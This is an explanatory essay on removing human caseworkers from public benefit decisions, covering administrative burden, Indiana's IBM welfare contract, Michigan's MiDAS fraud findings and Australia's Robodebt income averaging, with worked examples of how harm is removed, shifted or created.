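# Human involvement in automated public decisions: where the harm goes and when affected people are heard

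## What it means to take people out of a public decision

Governments decide millions of individual cases every year, such as who receives a benefit, how many hours of home care a person gets, who pays a fine and which claim an investigator opens. In many countries computer systems now do some or all of that work. An automated decision is one that a computer system produces without an official judging the individual case. In decision support, a system scores, ranks or recommends, while an official formally decides and may have the power to override the result (replace it with a different one). The systems range from fixed if-then rules that programmers write to models that learn patterns from past cases.

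One reason to automate public decisions is to save money and time. Another is that officials are inconsistent and sometimes prejudiced, so two people in the same position may get different answers. Researchers disagree about whether automation fixes this. Removing officials may remove the harm they do, or it may shift that harm to another step of the process or onto other people. A related question is whether it matters when a government hears the affected people, meaning those whose benefits, care, liberty or money the decision concerns. It could hear them before it buys a system, while engineers design it, or only after it has gone wrong.

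### The steps of a benefit claim

A hypothetical cleaner with irregular hours loses one of her two jobs and claims unemployment benefit. Long before she applied, legislators wrote the rule that sets the conditions, and policy staff settled what it left vague, such as what counts as being available for work. An official applying the rule to her case can notice that it fits badly, but a program makes an exception only if the people who wrote it foresaw the need. *A Technical Typology of AI Systems in Public Administration* (Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a rule that refuses benefits after more than six months of continuous unemployment. That rule mentions neither sex nor children, but it may still exclude women who took maternity leave.

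Taking people out also changes how facts are gathered. A caseworker finds facts by asking for payslips, ringing an employer or noticing that two records describe the same job. Where records are poor, the caseworker has to estimate some of them. *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* (Bovens and Zouridis, 2002) describes officials who had to estimate the incomes of students' parents who were small shopkeepers without adequate accounts. An automated system takes its facts from the databases that the agency has linked to it. If an entry is wrong or outdated, the system uses the wrong income for the cleaner, who may not know that the entry exists.

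Agencies also look for error and fraud. An agency that scores claims by computer for this purpose has to choose a target, which the score is meant to predict, and a threshold, above which a claim goes to an investigator. "Overpayment" and "deliberate fraud" are different targets and will pick out different people, because an overpayment can also result from a claimant's honest mistake or a mistake by the agency. In an invented example, 200 of 10,000 claims contain an overpayment, and the threshold catches 90 per cent of these while wrongly flagging 5 per cent of the rest. Investigators then receive 670 claims, of which 180 contain an overpayment and 490 do not. A higher threshold would spare some of the 490 but miss some of the 180. Choosing the threshold therefore means judging how much trouble for honest claimants a recovered overpayment is worth, and a manager or contractor usually makes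 that judgement once, for everybody.

Being selected for a check can hurt people even when the investigator clears them, because their payments may stop during the check while they look for documents. An official who selects cases by hand may choose them by surname or neighbourhood, and a model that learns from those choices may repeat the pattern.

At the decision stage, an official weighs the evidence, resolves doubts and sometimes makes an exception. The official may wrongly refuse a claim or wrongly award one, and the claimant may not mind a wrongful award until the agency asks for the money back. The notice then tells the cleaner the result, but if it leaves out the reason, she cannot tell which fact to dispute. The notice should also direct her to someone who answers for the decision. With automation, as Rystrøm and colleagues point out, responsibility may lie with the official who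 relied on the output, the agency that deployed the system or the vendor that built it.

On appeal, a person listens to the cleaner, perhaps for the first time in the process. An error that could have been corrected becomes permanent if she misses the deadline, cannot get through on the telephone or gives up. In the last step, debt recovery, staff can recheck the sum, agree to instalments or write the debt off. If nobody does, she loses rent money because of a mistake in the data several steps earlier.

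Automation rarely removes people from all eight steps. It usually removes the official who found the facts, judged the case and listened, while legislators, managers, programmers and appeal staff remain.

### From caseworkers to system designers

The standard account of that official is the political scientist Michael Lipsky's *Street-Level Bureaucracy* (1980). Street-level bureaucrats are public employees, such as teachers, police officers, welfare workers and lower-court judges, who deal with citizens directly and have considerable discretion, meaning room to judge how a rule applies to a particular case. Lipsky argued that their decisions together make up the policy that citizens actually get. These workers have too many clients, too little time and rulebooks too long and contradictory to enforce except selectively. They cope by developing routines and sorting people into types. Because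 supervisors seldom see the work, these routines come to reflect the workers' own prejudices and those of their society.

His example is the Boston Housing Authority, which in 1968, under pressure from the federal housing department, adopted a rule to integrate its housing projects racially. Staff were to offer applicants places only in the three projects with the highest vacancy ratios, and anyone who refused went to the bottom of the waiting list. The rule was supposed to eliminate staff discretion, but it failed. Employees who wanted to keep favouring elderly, poor white tenants told them how to qualify as emergencies, while other applicants' files went missing. Managers of individual projects did not report vacancies to the central office. A computer that assigned the flats would have stopped the trick with the files but not the unreported vacancies, because managers could still have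 left those out of the data it used.

Lipsky wrote that many street-level tasks are too complicated to reduce to a programmed format, and that the public wants compassion for special circumstances as well as impartiality. He therefore did not conclude that discretion should be eliminated. *Street Level Bureaucracy and the Corrupted World of Management*, a later critique, holds that he paid too little attention to managers' discretion. That omission matters more once managers choose the thresholds.

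Bovens and Zouridis described how computers changed one such office, the Dutch State Student Grants Department. Until the mid-1960s, its officials judged whether each applicant was gifted enough and poor enough for a grant. They knew many of the students and sometimes rang to ask how they were getting on. They also gave a girl less than a boy because she could sew her own clothes, and a head of department who saw a student arrive by car decided that anyone with a car could pay for his own education. When the department began to mechanise, automating one step meant standardising the steps before it, so officials gradually lost discretion. By the early 1980s, the official responsible for a grant did little more than press a button to accept the computer's proposal. After a new Student Finance Act in 1986, clerks typed in the forms and the computer decided. A person assessed an application only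 if the student lodged a formal objection.

Bovens and Zouridis call an office of this kind, where officials still handle cases but do so through software, a screen-level bureaucracy. In the system-level bureaucracy that follows it, no official takes part in routine cases, and the central employees are the people who design and link the systems. Bovens and Zouridis regard these designers as the new street-level bureaucrats. Designers decide which definition to use and how to settle a vague term, and their choice applies to every claimant. In the grants system, they made one such choice about students' travel expenses, and an administrative court later rejected that interpretation of the law. Bovens and Zouridis add that the Netherlands never explicitly debated whether it wanted this transformation. They limit their argument to large agencies that process thousands of cases under a legal framework,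 and leave open whether teaching, nursing or policing would change in the same way.

Bovens and Zouridis cite research by Groothuis and Svensson (2000) in comparable agencies, where the legal quality of decisions rose strongly when an expert system (a program that applies coded legal rules) fully supported the decision. Most errors occurred where the support was incomplete and civil servants relied on it too heavily. This is an instance of automation bias, the tendency to accept a system's output despite evidence that it is wrong. Bovens and Zouridis therefore suspect that the middle arrangement, in which an official works at a screen, may be the worst of the three.

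### The work that claimants do

Claimants do work too, and automation can add to it or reduce it. Administrative burden is the time, paperwork and stress that a person bears in dealing with the state. *Administrative Burden* (Moynihan, Herd and Harvey, 2014) divides it into three costs, and *Administrative Burdens in the Social Safety Net* (Herd and Moynihan, 2025) still uses that division. Learning costs are the effort of finding out that a programme exists, whether one qualifies and how to apply. Compliance costs are the forms, documents and renewals. Psychological costs include stigma, the loss of autonomy and the strain of the process.

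These burdens keep eligible people away. In surveys that Moynihan and colleagues cite, 43 per cent of those entitled to the Earned Income Tax Credit, a US benefit for low-paid workers, did not know of it, and 33 per cent wrongly believed they did not qualify. In another survey, 27 per cent of people who probably qualified for food stamps but did not receive them said they would not apply; many disliked depending on the government or being seen with the stamps in a shop. None of these people would appear in a count of wrongful refusals, because nobody refused them. The process can also harm people directly. *How Administrative Burdens Can Harm Health*, a brief from the Robert Wood Johnson Foundation, an American health charity, names the stress of dealing with a burdensome bureaucracy as a possible cause of ill health, alongside the loss of the benefit.

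Administrative burden existed before computers. Lipsky reports that New York City cut acceptance rates for new welfare cases by 17 per cent at seven centres by tightening the application process, which included demanding more documents. Moynihan and colleagues accept that burden often serves a legitimate purpose, and they treat the division of the work between the state and the individual as a political choice.

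Automation can move work from citizens to the state or from the state to citizens. *Can Robots Understand Welfare?* (Considine, McGann and colleagues, 2022) describes the Dutch child benefit system, in which registering a birth gives the child an identifying number, software uses the number to gather official records and fill in an application, and the parents only have to verify it. The state has taken over most of the compliance work. At the student grants agency, by contrast, the clerks who typed in the forms were disappearing by the late 1990s because students entered the data themselves. Even when the average burden falls, some groups may benefit less than others. *Fewer Burdens but Greater Inequality?* (Herd and Moynihan, 2023) reports that average burdens in US social programmes had fallen over thirty years, while inequality in who bears them had grown along lines of race, place and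 income.

### Whether harm disappears or moves

The case for removing officials starts from the fact that people with power over others use it unevenly, often without noticing, and that written rules do not stop them. Lipsky and the Dutch grants office both illustrate this. A program cannot refuse an applicant because of her manner or her car if it has no information about them. It treats cases alike when the facts it holds about them are the same. If programmers wrote its rules by hand, people can inspect them, and one correction fixes every later decision, whereas retraining several hundred caseworkers may not. Australia's health department cited inconsistency among assessors when it automated part of its aged care assessments.

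People who think automation only moves harm can accept nearly all of this. They argue that the clerk's discretion covered several tasks, which now fall to someone else or to no one. Designers interpret the vague terms, and databases or the claimant supply the facts. Exceptions for unforeseen cases may disappear, which Bovens and Zouridis call a second form of arbitrariness, caused by rigidity instead of partiality. Considine and colleagues, writing about Australia's plan to automate most of its employment services, acknowledge that frontline workers bring biases into the system but still expect a trade-off between consistency and responsiveness to personal circumstances. *Diagnosing and Addressing Emergent Harms in the Design Process of Public AI* (Nouws, Martinez de Rituerto de Troya and colleagues, 2023) traces discriminatory outcomes, arbitrary decisions and lack of recourse partly to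 choices made during design.

The evidence so far does not settle the matter. The sewing girl and the missing Boston files show that officials' bias was real, but they are individual cases and don't show how common it was. The worry about rigidity is largely an argument from principle. Much probably depends on the kind of decision. When the law sets an if-then rule and the facts are already reliably recorded, a caseworker can add little and may introduce errors. But a decision needs a caseworker when someone has to discover the facts or the law requires officials to weigh competing interests.

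Comparing outcomes before and after automation can be more informative than either general claim if it distinguishes harm that is removed, shifted or newly created. Harm is removed when a loss caused by the old process stops and no comparable loss replaces it. Harm is shifted when it persists but arises at another step or falls on other people. Harm is newly created when it has no counterpart in the old process, in kind or in amount, such as a debt notice sent to someone no official would have suspected. Telling these apart requires comparing the number of errors, their severity, how many the agency corrects and how fast, and who bears them.

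Take an agency that handles 10,000 claims a year and wrongly refuses 500 of them, both before and after automation. (All the figures here are invented.) Before, caseworkers and appeal staff put 300 of the 500 right, which leaves 200 people without money the state owes them. Afterwards there is no caseworker to ring, fewer people appeal, and the agency corrects only 150. Now 350 people go without. In general,

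uncorrected refusals = wrongful refusals × (1 − share corrected),

which gives 500 × 0.4 = 200 before and 500 × 0.7 = 350 after. An auditor who looked only at the decision would report an error rate of 5 per cent in both years and conclude that nothing had changed.

Suppose a corrected refusal took three weeks to put right before and takes ten weeks now, and an uncorrected one means losing a full year of benefit. The total weeks of missing benefit then also rise, from 11,300 to 19,700, or by about 74 per cent. Suppose too that 100 of the original 200 people whose wrongful refusals went uncorrected had no internet access or read the official language poorly, and that the same is true of 260 of the later 350. Losses among everyone else have then fallen slightly, from 100 to 90, so most claimants could truthfully call the new system an improvement. On these figures, ten losses have shifted from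 one group to the other, and 150 are new and arise at the appeal. Better decisions could have made up for this, but only if they were much better. With only 30 per cent of errors corrected, a system that cut wrongful refusals by 40 per cent, to 300, would still leave 210 errors uncorrected, more than the old process did.

Real agencies seldom publish the data this calculation needs. Counting wrongful refusals requires someone to re-examine a random sample of cases, because appeals only bring to light the errors of those who appealed. A fall in appeals may mean that decisions have improved or that the appeal form puts more people off. Many corrections under the old process were made in phone calls that nobody recorded, so that process looks worse on paper than it was. Governments also often tighten the rules in the same year they install the software, and then no comparison can separate the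 effects of the two changes. Different kinds of harm can't be added together either, since there is no formula for how many late payments equal one eviction.

### When affected people are heard

A safeguard is any arrangement meant to prevent, detect or repair a wrong decision, including a decision not to build the system. Which safeguards remain possible depends partly on the stage of involvement, the point at which a government consults affected people or gives them power. Before purchase, they can still oppose the system altogether, and the government loses little by agreeing. During design, they can dispute the target, the data and the threshold. Before launch, they can try out the finished system and object to it, although by then the agency has spent money and staked its reputation on it. In operation, they can report the errors they meet. Bovens and Zouridis proposed two safeguards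 for this stage, panels of clients to review and refine a system and hardship clauses that let a citizen raise circumstances the program leaves out. After harm, people can seek repayment, compensation or the end of the system, but they usually need lawyers, journalists or members of parliament to get it.

Early involvement seems to be unusual. AUTO-WELF's *Getting people involved in welfare automation*, a policy brief from a three-year research project in eight European countries, reports that caseworkers and affected people rarely take a direct part in developing, designing or implementing automated systems. The project observed such systems being introduced and held workshops with both groups, but the brief doesn't count how often either group was involved. Its recommendations include a duty on public bodies to involve both groups in design and a national algorithm ombudsman to represent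 the public.

People may speak at any stage without anyone having to listen. The usual measure of their power over the decision is the ladder that Sherry Arnstein, an American specialist in citizen participation, set out in *A Ladder of Citizen Participation* (1969). It has eight rungs. The lowest two, manipulation and therapy, are non-participation, in which officials set out to educate or "cure" the public. Arnstein called the next three, informing, consultation and placation, tokenism, because people may hear and be heard but cannot make officials act on what they say. Citizens hold a share of the decision, or the whole of it, only on the top three rungs, which are partnership, delegated power and citizen control. A panel that first meets after launch but can switch the system off may therefore stand higher on the ladder than a public meeting held before purchase.

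## Indiana: replacing caseworkers with call centres and online forms

In December 2006 the US state of Indiana signed a ten-year, $1.3 billion contract with IBM to change how people claimed food stamps (SNAP), cash aid for poor families with children (TANF) and Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes. The changeover, which began in 2007, removed the caseworkers who had gathered the facts and listened to claimants. State officials still had the final say on who was eligible, so the decision itself was not automated.

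Under the old system, each local caseworker had a list of families, met them face to face and guided them through the whole application. In *Certification and Recertification in Welfare Programs*, the economists Wu and Meyer (2023) describe the new system, in which people applied online or by telephone. About 1,500 of the 2,200 employees of the state's Family and Social Services Administration (FSSA) moved to IBM's call centres, where a computer placed tasks in a queue and callers reached a different operator each time. IBM also wanted every record in electronic form, so claimants had to resubmit documents that the local office held only on paper.

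The governor, Mitch Daniels, had called the old arrangement "America's worst welfare system". According to the Indiana Supreme Court's *State of Indiana v. International Business Machines Corporation* (2016), he complained of errors, fraud, waste, bad working conditions and very poor service. Officials expected the new system to cut administrative costs and to let people apply without visiting an office. They also feared, with some reason, that personal relationships between caseworkers and claimants invited fraud. In one case a caseworker colluded with members of an Indianapolis church congregation to take $62,000 in food stamps and cash aid. But Daniels's claim looks exaggerated, at least for food stamps. Wu and Meyer report that Indiana's food stamp error rates in 2007 were slightly above the national average and below those of neighbouring Ohio and Michigan.

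Indiana took its model of remote applications from Texas. In 2007, Texas cancelled a contract with Accenture, a consulting firm, after a trial in two counties wrongly ended thousands of cases in the state's children's health insurance programme.

### How a missing document became a refusal

A claimant had to prove eligibility when applying and again at recertification, every six or twelve months. The Indiana Supreme Court's *Perdue v. Gargano* (2012) describes the steps. FSSA's computer scheduled an interview, by telephone or in person depending on the county. The claimant then received Form 2032, with boxes ticked for the categories of proof the agency wanted, such as bank accounts or identity. If any required document was missing at the deadline, the agency refused the application or stopped the benefit. It then sent a notice with a numbered code, a standard phrase such as "Failure to cooperate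 in verifying income", and a freephone number.

The notice did not name the missing document. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), whose Indiana branch sued the state over these refusals, said claimants could be asked for up to 20 or 30 documents. A claimant who had sent 25 papers and got back a code for "income" could not tell whether a payslip was missing or illegible, or whether FSSA had lost the whole envelope. The Indianapolis Business Journal reported FSSA's reply that staff had already contacted claimants several times, and that the code gave claimants enough information to correct the application or appeal.

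Sheila Perdue received food stamps and Medicaid. The agency knew she had a hearing impairment, but its system automatically scheduled her for a telephone interview, which the trial court later held violated disability law, according to The Indiana Lawyer's *Social-services recipients entitled to injunctive relief*. Her lawyers' account, the ACLU of Indiana's *Indiana Supreme Court Ruling Provides Neediest Hoosiers*, adds that she afterwards thought she had done her best to provide everything the agency wanted. Months later, FSSA notified her that it was ending her benefits for "failure to cooperate" in establishing her eligibility. A caseworker who knew her would probably have met her in person and told her which paper was missing.

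The fault often lay with the agency or IBM. Wu and Meyer, citing Virginia Eubanks's book *Automating Inequality* (2018), report that about 11,000 documents were unprocessed in December 2007 and nearly 283,000 had been lost by early 2009. Tens of thousands of calls went unanswered. One woman lost her benefits after missing her recertification interview, even though she had rung the call centre to explain that she was in hospital with terminal cancer.

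Some operators fell so far behind that they recommended refusing applications early to make their work look punctual. Applicants then had to reapply or appeal, which could take months. IBM's contract may have encouraged this. During the rollout, IBM paid the state compensation for missing timeliness targets, but the contract's penalties for inaccurate processing would apply only once the system covered every county, which never happened.

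In 2012 the Indiana Supreme Court ruled that the notices violated the constitutional right to due process, meaning fair procedure before the state takes away someone's property, which includes these benefits. A notice had to give the individual facts behind a denial. The judges adopted a federal appeals court's reasoning that people tend to assume a government agency's calculations are correct, so mistakes go uncorrected if nobody explains the calculations. The state won on other points. It could keep denying food stamps for a "failure" to cooperate, although the claimants argued that federal law required a deliberate refusal. Perdue was entitled to reasonable accommodation of her disability, but not necessarily to the caseworker the trial court had ordered.

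### Comparing counties with and without the new system

IBM introduced the system in three waves: 12 mostly rural counties in October 2007, 27 more in March 2008 and 20 in May 2008. It then stopped, at 59 of 92 counties with 48 per cent of the state's caseload. Wu and Meyer used this to estimate what the system did to enrolment. A simple before-and-after count would mislead, because the recession of 2008 pushed up applications everywhere. They therefore compared changes in the two groups of counties, a method called difference-in-differences:

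effect = (change in automated counties) − (change in other counties).

In the version they estimated,

log(enrolment) = county effect + month effect + β × automated + other factors + error,

where "automated" is 1 for a county after the system arrives there and 0 otherwise. The county effect absorbs lasting differences, such as the greater poverty of the automated counties, and the month effect absorbs shocks that hit the whole state. What remains, β, is roughly the proportional change in enrolment due to the system. A second version estimates a separate effect for each quarter before and after the change.

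The method works only if both groups would have followed the same trend without IBM. Nobody can observe that directly, but food stamp enrolment in the two groups had moved in parallel for 18 years. Wu and Meyer excluded the two most populous counties, which contain Indianapolis and the Indiana suburbs of Chicago, because they differed too much from the rest. They used administrative records on nearly 3 million recipients, linked to tax data.

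| Programme | Enrolment one year after automation | Average over three years | Four years after the system ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Food stamps | −15% | −10.1% | −3% (not statistically significant) |
| Cash aid | −24% | −19.0% | No difference |
| Medicaid | −4% | −2.8% | −2% |

These figures compare automated counties with the others, so enrolment could rise in an automated county and still be lower than it would have been without the new system. The Medicaid estimate is the weakest of the three. Neighbouring counties received the system together, which leaves only six independent groups. When Wu and Meyer allowed for this, the short-run effect on Medicaid was no longer statistically significant, but the effects on food stamps and cash aid were still significant at the 10 per cent level.

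New enrolments fell by similar amounts in all three programmes, and most of the difference between programmes came from existing recipients leaving. The share leaving each month rose by 1.05 percentage points for cash aid and 0.74 for food stamps, but hardly at all for Medicaid. Families on cash aid had to recertify every six months and report every change in income, whereas Medicaid recipients usually recertified once a year, so there were more chances for a cash aid document to be lost. Cash aid recipients were also poorer on average and may have coped worse with forms. To test this explanation, Wu and Meyer followed people who received all three benefits when the rollout began. These people still lost cash aid much more often than Medicaid, which points to the paperwork rules.

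### Who dropped out

Economists disagree about whom administrative burden keeps out. It may be the people who need the money least, because a small benefit isn't worth their time, or the people in the greatest difficulty, who can't get through the process. In Indiana it seems to have been both, at different stages. New food stamp recipients in the automated counties had incomes 8.9 per cent lower than the comparison would predict and disability rates 6.7 per cent higher, so the people put off by the application were, on average, better off. But people who lost food stamps after enrolling also had incomes 7.9 per cent lower than predicted and disability rates 5.1 per cent higher, and they had been on the programme longer. These incomes come from tax records for 2005 to 2007, so the loss of benefits cannot have caused the difference.

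Looking only at the average recipient would hide the second group. The people left on food stamps after automation were slightly needier than before, which an official could present as better targeting. Food stamp enrolment also fell by 8.3 percentage points more in counties with above-median poverty than in other counties.

### What the comparison cannot separate

The study estimates the combined effect of everything Indiana changed. Claimants in the automated counties lost their caseworkers and, at the same time, had to deal with undertrained operators, faulty technology, a private contractor and a demand for fresh copies of their documents. No county got well-staffed call centres, or kept its caseworkers while using the same software. The results therefore don't show whether a competent version would have worked. They are also poor evidence against automation in general, since some forms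 of it, such as automatic renewal, cut paperwork.

The effect of privatisation is especially hard to isolate because IBM's first task under the contract was to help the state process applications under the old procedures in every county, including those the new system never reached. If outsourcing also did harm in those counties, the comparison does not measure that harm.

Wu and Meyer ruled out several other explanations. Unemployment followed similar trends in both groups of counties, and leaving out the 26 counties worst hit by the 2008 floods barely changed the results. Enrolment in Social Security pensions and Medicare, which IBM did not handle, barely changed, but enrolment in Supplemental Security Income, a federal payment to poor elderly and disabled people, fell by 2 to 3 per cent. Wu and Meyer suggest that claimants no longer heard about it from a caseworker. That is plausible,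 but the fall could also mean that the two groups of counties differed in some way that Wu and Meyer's method did not account for.

Enrolment is also an imperfect measure of harm. A person who leaves food stamps may have been ineligible or may have found work, and the study did not check individual files for wrongful refusals. The difference between the groups measures how many fewer people had benefits, and the income data suggest that many of the people who lost benefits needed them.

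### Cancellation and the lawsuits

The state told recipients about the changes in March 2007, after it had signed the contract, which counts only as "informing" on Arnstein's ladder. Problems appeared immediately in the first 12 counties, including late decisions and trouble at the call centre, but the state still approved the expansion to 47 more. In December 2008, Daniels was still calling the new system "far better than what preceded it". By then, the ACLU of Indiana had sued on behalf of Perdue and other claimants.

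The state halted the rollout in January 2009. In March it sent IBM a list of 36 problems, and later that year the federal agency in charge of Medicaid wrote to FSSA about complaints from advocates, lawyers, legislators and consumers of long waits and wrongful removals from the programme. In October the state gave notice that it would end the contract in December. It moved to a hybrid system that kept much of the technology but returned eligibility decisions to local offices and gave claimants more chances to see a caseworker. Food stamp enrolment in the automated counties had begun to recover around the time IBM and the state agreed on corrections in 2009.

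Indiana and IBM then sued each other. The judge at the first trial found for IBM in 2012, though he said that "Neither party deserves to win this case" (Law360, 2012). An appeal court reversed him on the central point in 2014, holding that the contract's main purpose was to serve poor people lawfully and that IBM had failed to do so (The Indiana Lawyer, *Appeals court*). In 2016 the Indiana Supreme Court agreed that IBM had seriously breached the contract, but on the narrower ground that it had not met the contract's performance standards. The recession and the floods did not excuse IBM, because it had never used the contract's procedures for such events. The state had added to the strain by expanding IBM's work eleven times.

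In 2019 the court upheld $125 million in damages for the state, according to the official summary in Case Clips (2019). This was partly offset by what the state owed IBM, about $50 million according to Barnes & Thornburg's *State of Indiana Awarded $128 Million in IBM Case* (2017), a statement by the state's lawyers. Claimants were not parties to the case, so the award compensated the state for poor service and not the people who had gone without benefits. One judge dissented in part over the premise that the hybrid was "essentially the same" as the system IBM had promised. The hybrid cost more than that system, so some of the saving Indiana had hoped for may have come from cutting the local contact it later restored.

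### Removed, shifted or created

The change probably reduced the public money lost to overpayments. Wu and Meyer found that the share of Indiana's food stamp cases with overpayments fell sharply after 2008 compared with the rest of the country. This suggests that some of the people kept out were ineligible, as the state had intended. However, the figures cover the whole state and cannot show whether the automated counties improved more. They also come from audits of active cases, so they exclude anyone whose benefit the agency had wrongly stopped.

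The harm to claimants was mostly either shifted or new. Caseworkers had done part of the work of keeping track of documents, and now claimants had to do it all. An incomplete file that a caseworker might have fixed with a phone call now led to a refusal, which was officially the claimant's fault. The 283,000 lost documents and the refusals issued to meet a deadline look like new harm, at least in amount, since nothing suggests that local offices had failed on that scale.

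It is unclear how much of the fall in enrolment belongs under each heading, because people also lose benefits at recertification elsewhere. *Program Recertification Costs* (Homonoff and Somerville, 2021) studied food stamp recipients whose renewal interviews were scheduled later, which left them less time to finish the paperwork. Most of those who lost benefits as a result soon returned, but a quarter stayed off for more than a year, and those affected were as needy as the average recipient. Some eligible people also lost benefits under Indiana's old system because they missed deadlines. The new system made those deadlines much harder to meet, and the people it removed were poorer than those who would otherwise have left.

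## Michigan and Robodebt: fraud findings and debts issued without a check

Indiana refused or stopped benefits when a document was missing. Michigan and Australia instead used computers to review benefits they had already paid and demand some of the money back. Both governments compared the income claimants had reported with what employers had reported. When the employers' figures covered a quarter or a year, both governments averaged them, as if the person had earned the same amount every week. Claimants who could not disprove the result in time owed the money.

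### How Michigan's system found fraud

Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency began using the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) in October 2013. The system ran without human backup until 7 August 2015, according to Government Technology, a trade magazine. Steve Gray, a law professor who managed a non-profit project for unemployed workers, told the radio station Michigan Public (2015) that MiDAS had replaced human adjudicators. He thought this could be good in itself, but he complained that the agency was searching so broadly that it was catching many innocent people.

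Claimants who later sued in a federal case, *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics*, described what happened after the computer found a mismatch. The system sent a multiple-choice questionnaire to the claimant's online account, which many people no longer checked because their benefits had ended. It asked whether they had intentionally given false information to get benefits and why they had believed they were entitled to them, but did not explain why they were suspected. The system automatically issued a fraud finding against anyone who failed to answer within ten days or chose an answer it counted as a sign of fraud. The agency then demanded the benefits back with interest, plus a penalty of up to four times their amount, and could take the money from wages and tax refunds.

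Fraud requires intent, but a mismatch shows only that two records differ. The system could infer intent from a claimant's failure to respond. Often the records did not actually conflict. Employers reported wages by the quarter, but benefits depended on weekly earnings. In an invented example, a man earns $6,500 in the first five weeks of a 13-week quarter, loses his job and truthfully reports no earnings for the other eight weeks. Averaging his wages over the quarter gives $500 a week, so he appears to have hidden $4,000. If he received $300 a week in benefits for those eight weeks, he now owes $2,400 plus a $9,600 penalty.

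Theresa Martin claimed unemployment benefits while underemployed in 2013. She told Northern Express, a local newspaper, that she was later billed almost $9,000. The state eventually exonerated her. Some claimants had to account for much older earnings. A state lawyer disclosed in court that the agency had also used MiDAS to search claims going back another six years, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *'No remedy' for unemployed falsely accused by Michigan's fraud system*.

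### What the 93 per cent and the 44 per cent measure

The best-known figure about MiDAS, reported in Michigan Public's *State review* (2016), is that 93 per cent of its fraud findings were wrong. This figure comes from the first batch of cases the state re-examined, when it had reviewed 22,427 of 53,633 findings and reversed 20,965 (Michigan Building Trades, 2017). The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency finished the review in August 2017. Its *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) gives a lower final figure for fully automated findings and a separate figure for cases that the computer started and then referred to an investigator.

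| Findings reviewed | Number | Share reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Fully automated, first batch (2016) | 22,427 | 93% |
| Fully automated, complete review (2017) | 40,195 | 85% |
| Started by computer, then referred to an investigator (2017) | 22,589 | 44% |

The complete review therefore reversed roughly 34,000 fully automated findings and 10,000 that an investigator had handled. It left out 4,955 cases that claimants had already taken through an appeal. The state auditor separately found that the fraud finding was upheld in only 8 per cent of appeals, according to Open Minds' *Michigan’s Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017). People with strong cases are more likely to appeal, so the appeal results probably overstate the error rate for everyone else.

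The agency said that in most of the fraud findings it reversed, people had received money they were not entitled to but had not intended to commit fraud. They might still have to repay the benefit, but would not owe the penalty. The agency also reversed findings that rested on averaged wages unless the employer supplied a weekly breakdown, which employers were often slow to do. Some of the people cleared this way may have committed fraud. But the agency was checking its own work and had reasons not to find too many mistakes.

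The gap between the 85 and 44 percent reversal rates may not reflect the investigators' work, because the two groups held different cases and the agency did not explain how it chose which ones to refer. If it sent investigators the most suspicious claims, more of those people would have been guilty, and the reversal rate would have been lower even if the investigators had contributed nothing. If it sent them the claims where fraud was doubtful, the comparison understates their effect. The agency had earlier described these cases as having "some level of staff involvement", which could mean anything from a proper inquiry to a brief look at the screen. A fair test would have assigned similar cases at random to an investigator or to the computer alone.

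The 44 per cent matters as much as the 93 per cent because it shows that the result can still be wrong almost half the time when an official takes part. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) breaks down the first 6,872 reversals in the group with staff involvement. In 72 per cent of them, the agency had averaged wages over an entire quarter, a practice the US Department of Labor later disallowed. In another 15 per cent, reviewers reached the claimant and learned something new.

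Staff may have shown automation bias by trusting the computer too much. But it is at least as likely that they were following a bad agency rule to treat an averaged wage as proof. An investigator can correct such an error only if the agency lets her reject the average and gives her time to call the employer.

The agency announced that from August 2015 only trained staff would decide fraud cases. Several people involved in the process doubted this, and John Philo of the Sugar Law Center, a legal charity, told Michigan Public (2016) that the state "continues to auto-adjudicate fraud cases".

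### Repair in Michigan

The state auditor found that the agency had failed to give proper notice in 2014, and people could not appeal in time against findings they had not heard of. US Congressman Sander Levin pressed for a review of every automated finding. The governor's office replied that state law barred it from reopening cases more than a year old. Levin said the Department of Labor had told him that this limit did not apply to cases in which the state had broken federal rules.

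The full review followed, with refunds of more than $20.8 million. The agency also promised to rewrite its letters and work with claimants' advocates, and in 2017 the state agreed to sweeping reforms, Bridge Michigan reports. The state later awarded the consulting firm Deloitte a $78 million contract to replace MiDAS. In June 2019 a new governor put Steve Gray, the critic from the advice project, in charge of the agency. His appointment gave the claimants' side more power than any public consultation would have.

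Compensation took longer. In 2015 the lawyer Jennifer Lord filed a class action, *Bauserman v. Unemployment Insurance Agency*, for people whose money the state had seized. The state argued they had sued too late. In 2022 the Michigan Supreme Court ruled that they could claim damages for violations of their due process rights under the state constitution, and the state settled that autumn for $20 million.

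### Income averaging in Australia

Australia's Department of Human Services ran the scheme known as Robodebt from 2015 to 2019 to recover overpaid social security benefits. The government expected the scheme to provide most of the A$1.7 billion that a wider package of measures would save over five years. A Royal Commission, Australia's most powerful form of public inquiry, reported on the scheme in July 2023. The report's overview, which barnoldlaw's *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023) reproduces at length, is the fullest short account of how the scheme worked.

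Benefit recipients reported their earnings every fortnight. Employers reported to the tax office what they had paid each worker over the tax year or part of it. The computer compared the two, and if they differed, the department asked the recipient to explain the difference online. If she didn't reply or couldn't explain it, the computer spread the employer's figure evenly over the fortnights in the period and compared the result with what she had declared.

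Take a woman who earns A$2,000 in each of 13 fortnights and then loses her job. She spends the other 13 fortnights of the tax year on benefit and truthfully reports no income for any of them. Her employer reports A$26,000 for the year, so the calculation is

averaged income = A$26,000 ÷ 26 = A$1,000 a fortnight.

The computer now records A$1,000 of income for each of the 13 fortnights she was on benefit, although she declared none, so she appears to have hidden A$13,000. Averaging has also halved her recorded income for the fortnights when she was working, but that doesn't help her, because she claimed no benefit then.

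The alleged debt depends on how fast the benefit falls as income rises. Assume, more simply than the real rules, that a recipient may earn A$100 a fortnight and loses 50 cents of benefit for every dollar above that. Then

alleged debt = 13 × 0.5 × (A$1,000 − A$100) = A$5,850,

and the 10 per cent penalty that the department added to such debts brings it to A$6,435. Her real debt is zero.

The calculation is accurate only for someone who earned the same amount in every fortnight of the period the employer gave. According to ANU Reporter, Professor Whiteford of the Australian National University analysed government data for the Royal Commission and found that almost no recipient with earnings had a completely stable income. Many were on benefit for only part of the year, like the woman in the example. Employers made this worse, since they could enter the whole financial year as the period even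 for someone who had worked only a few weeks of it.

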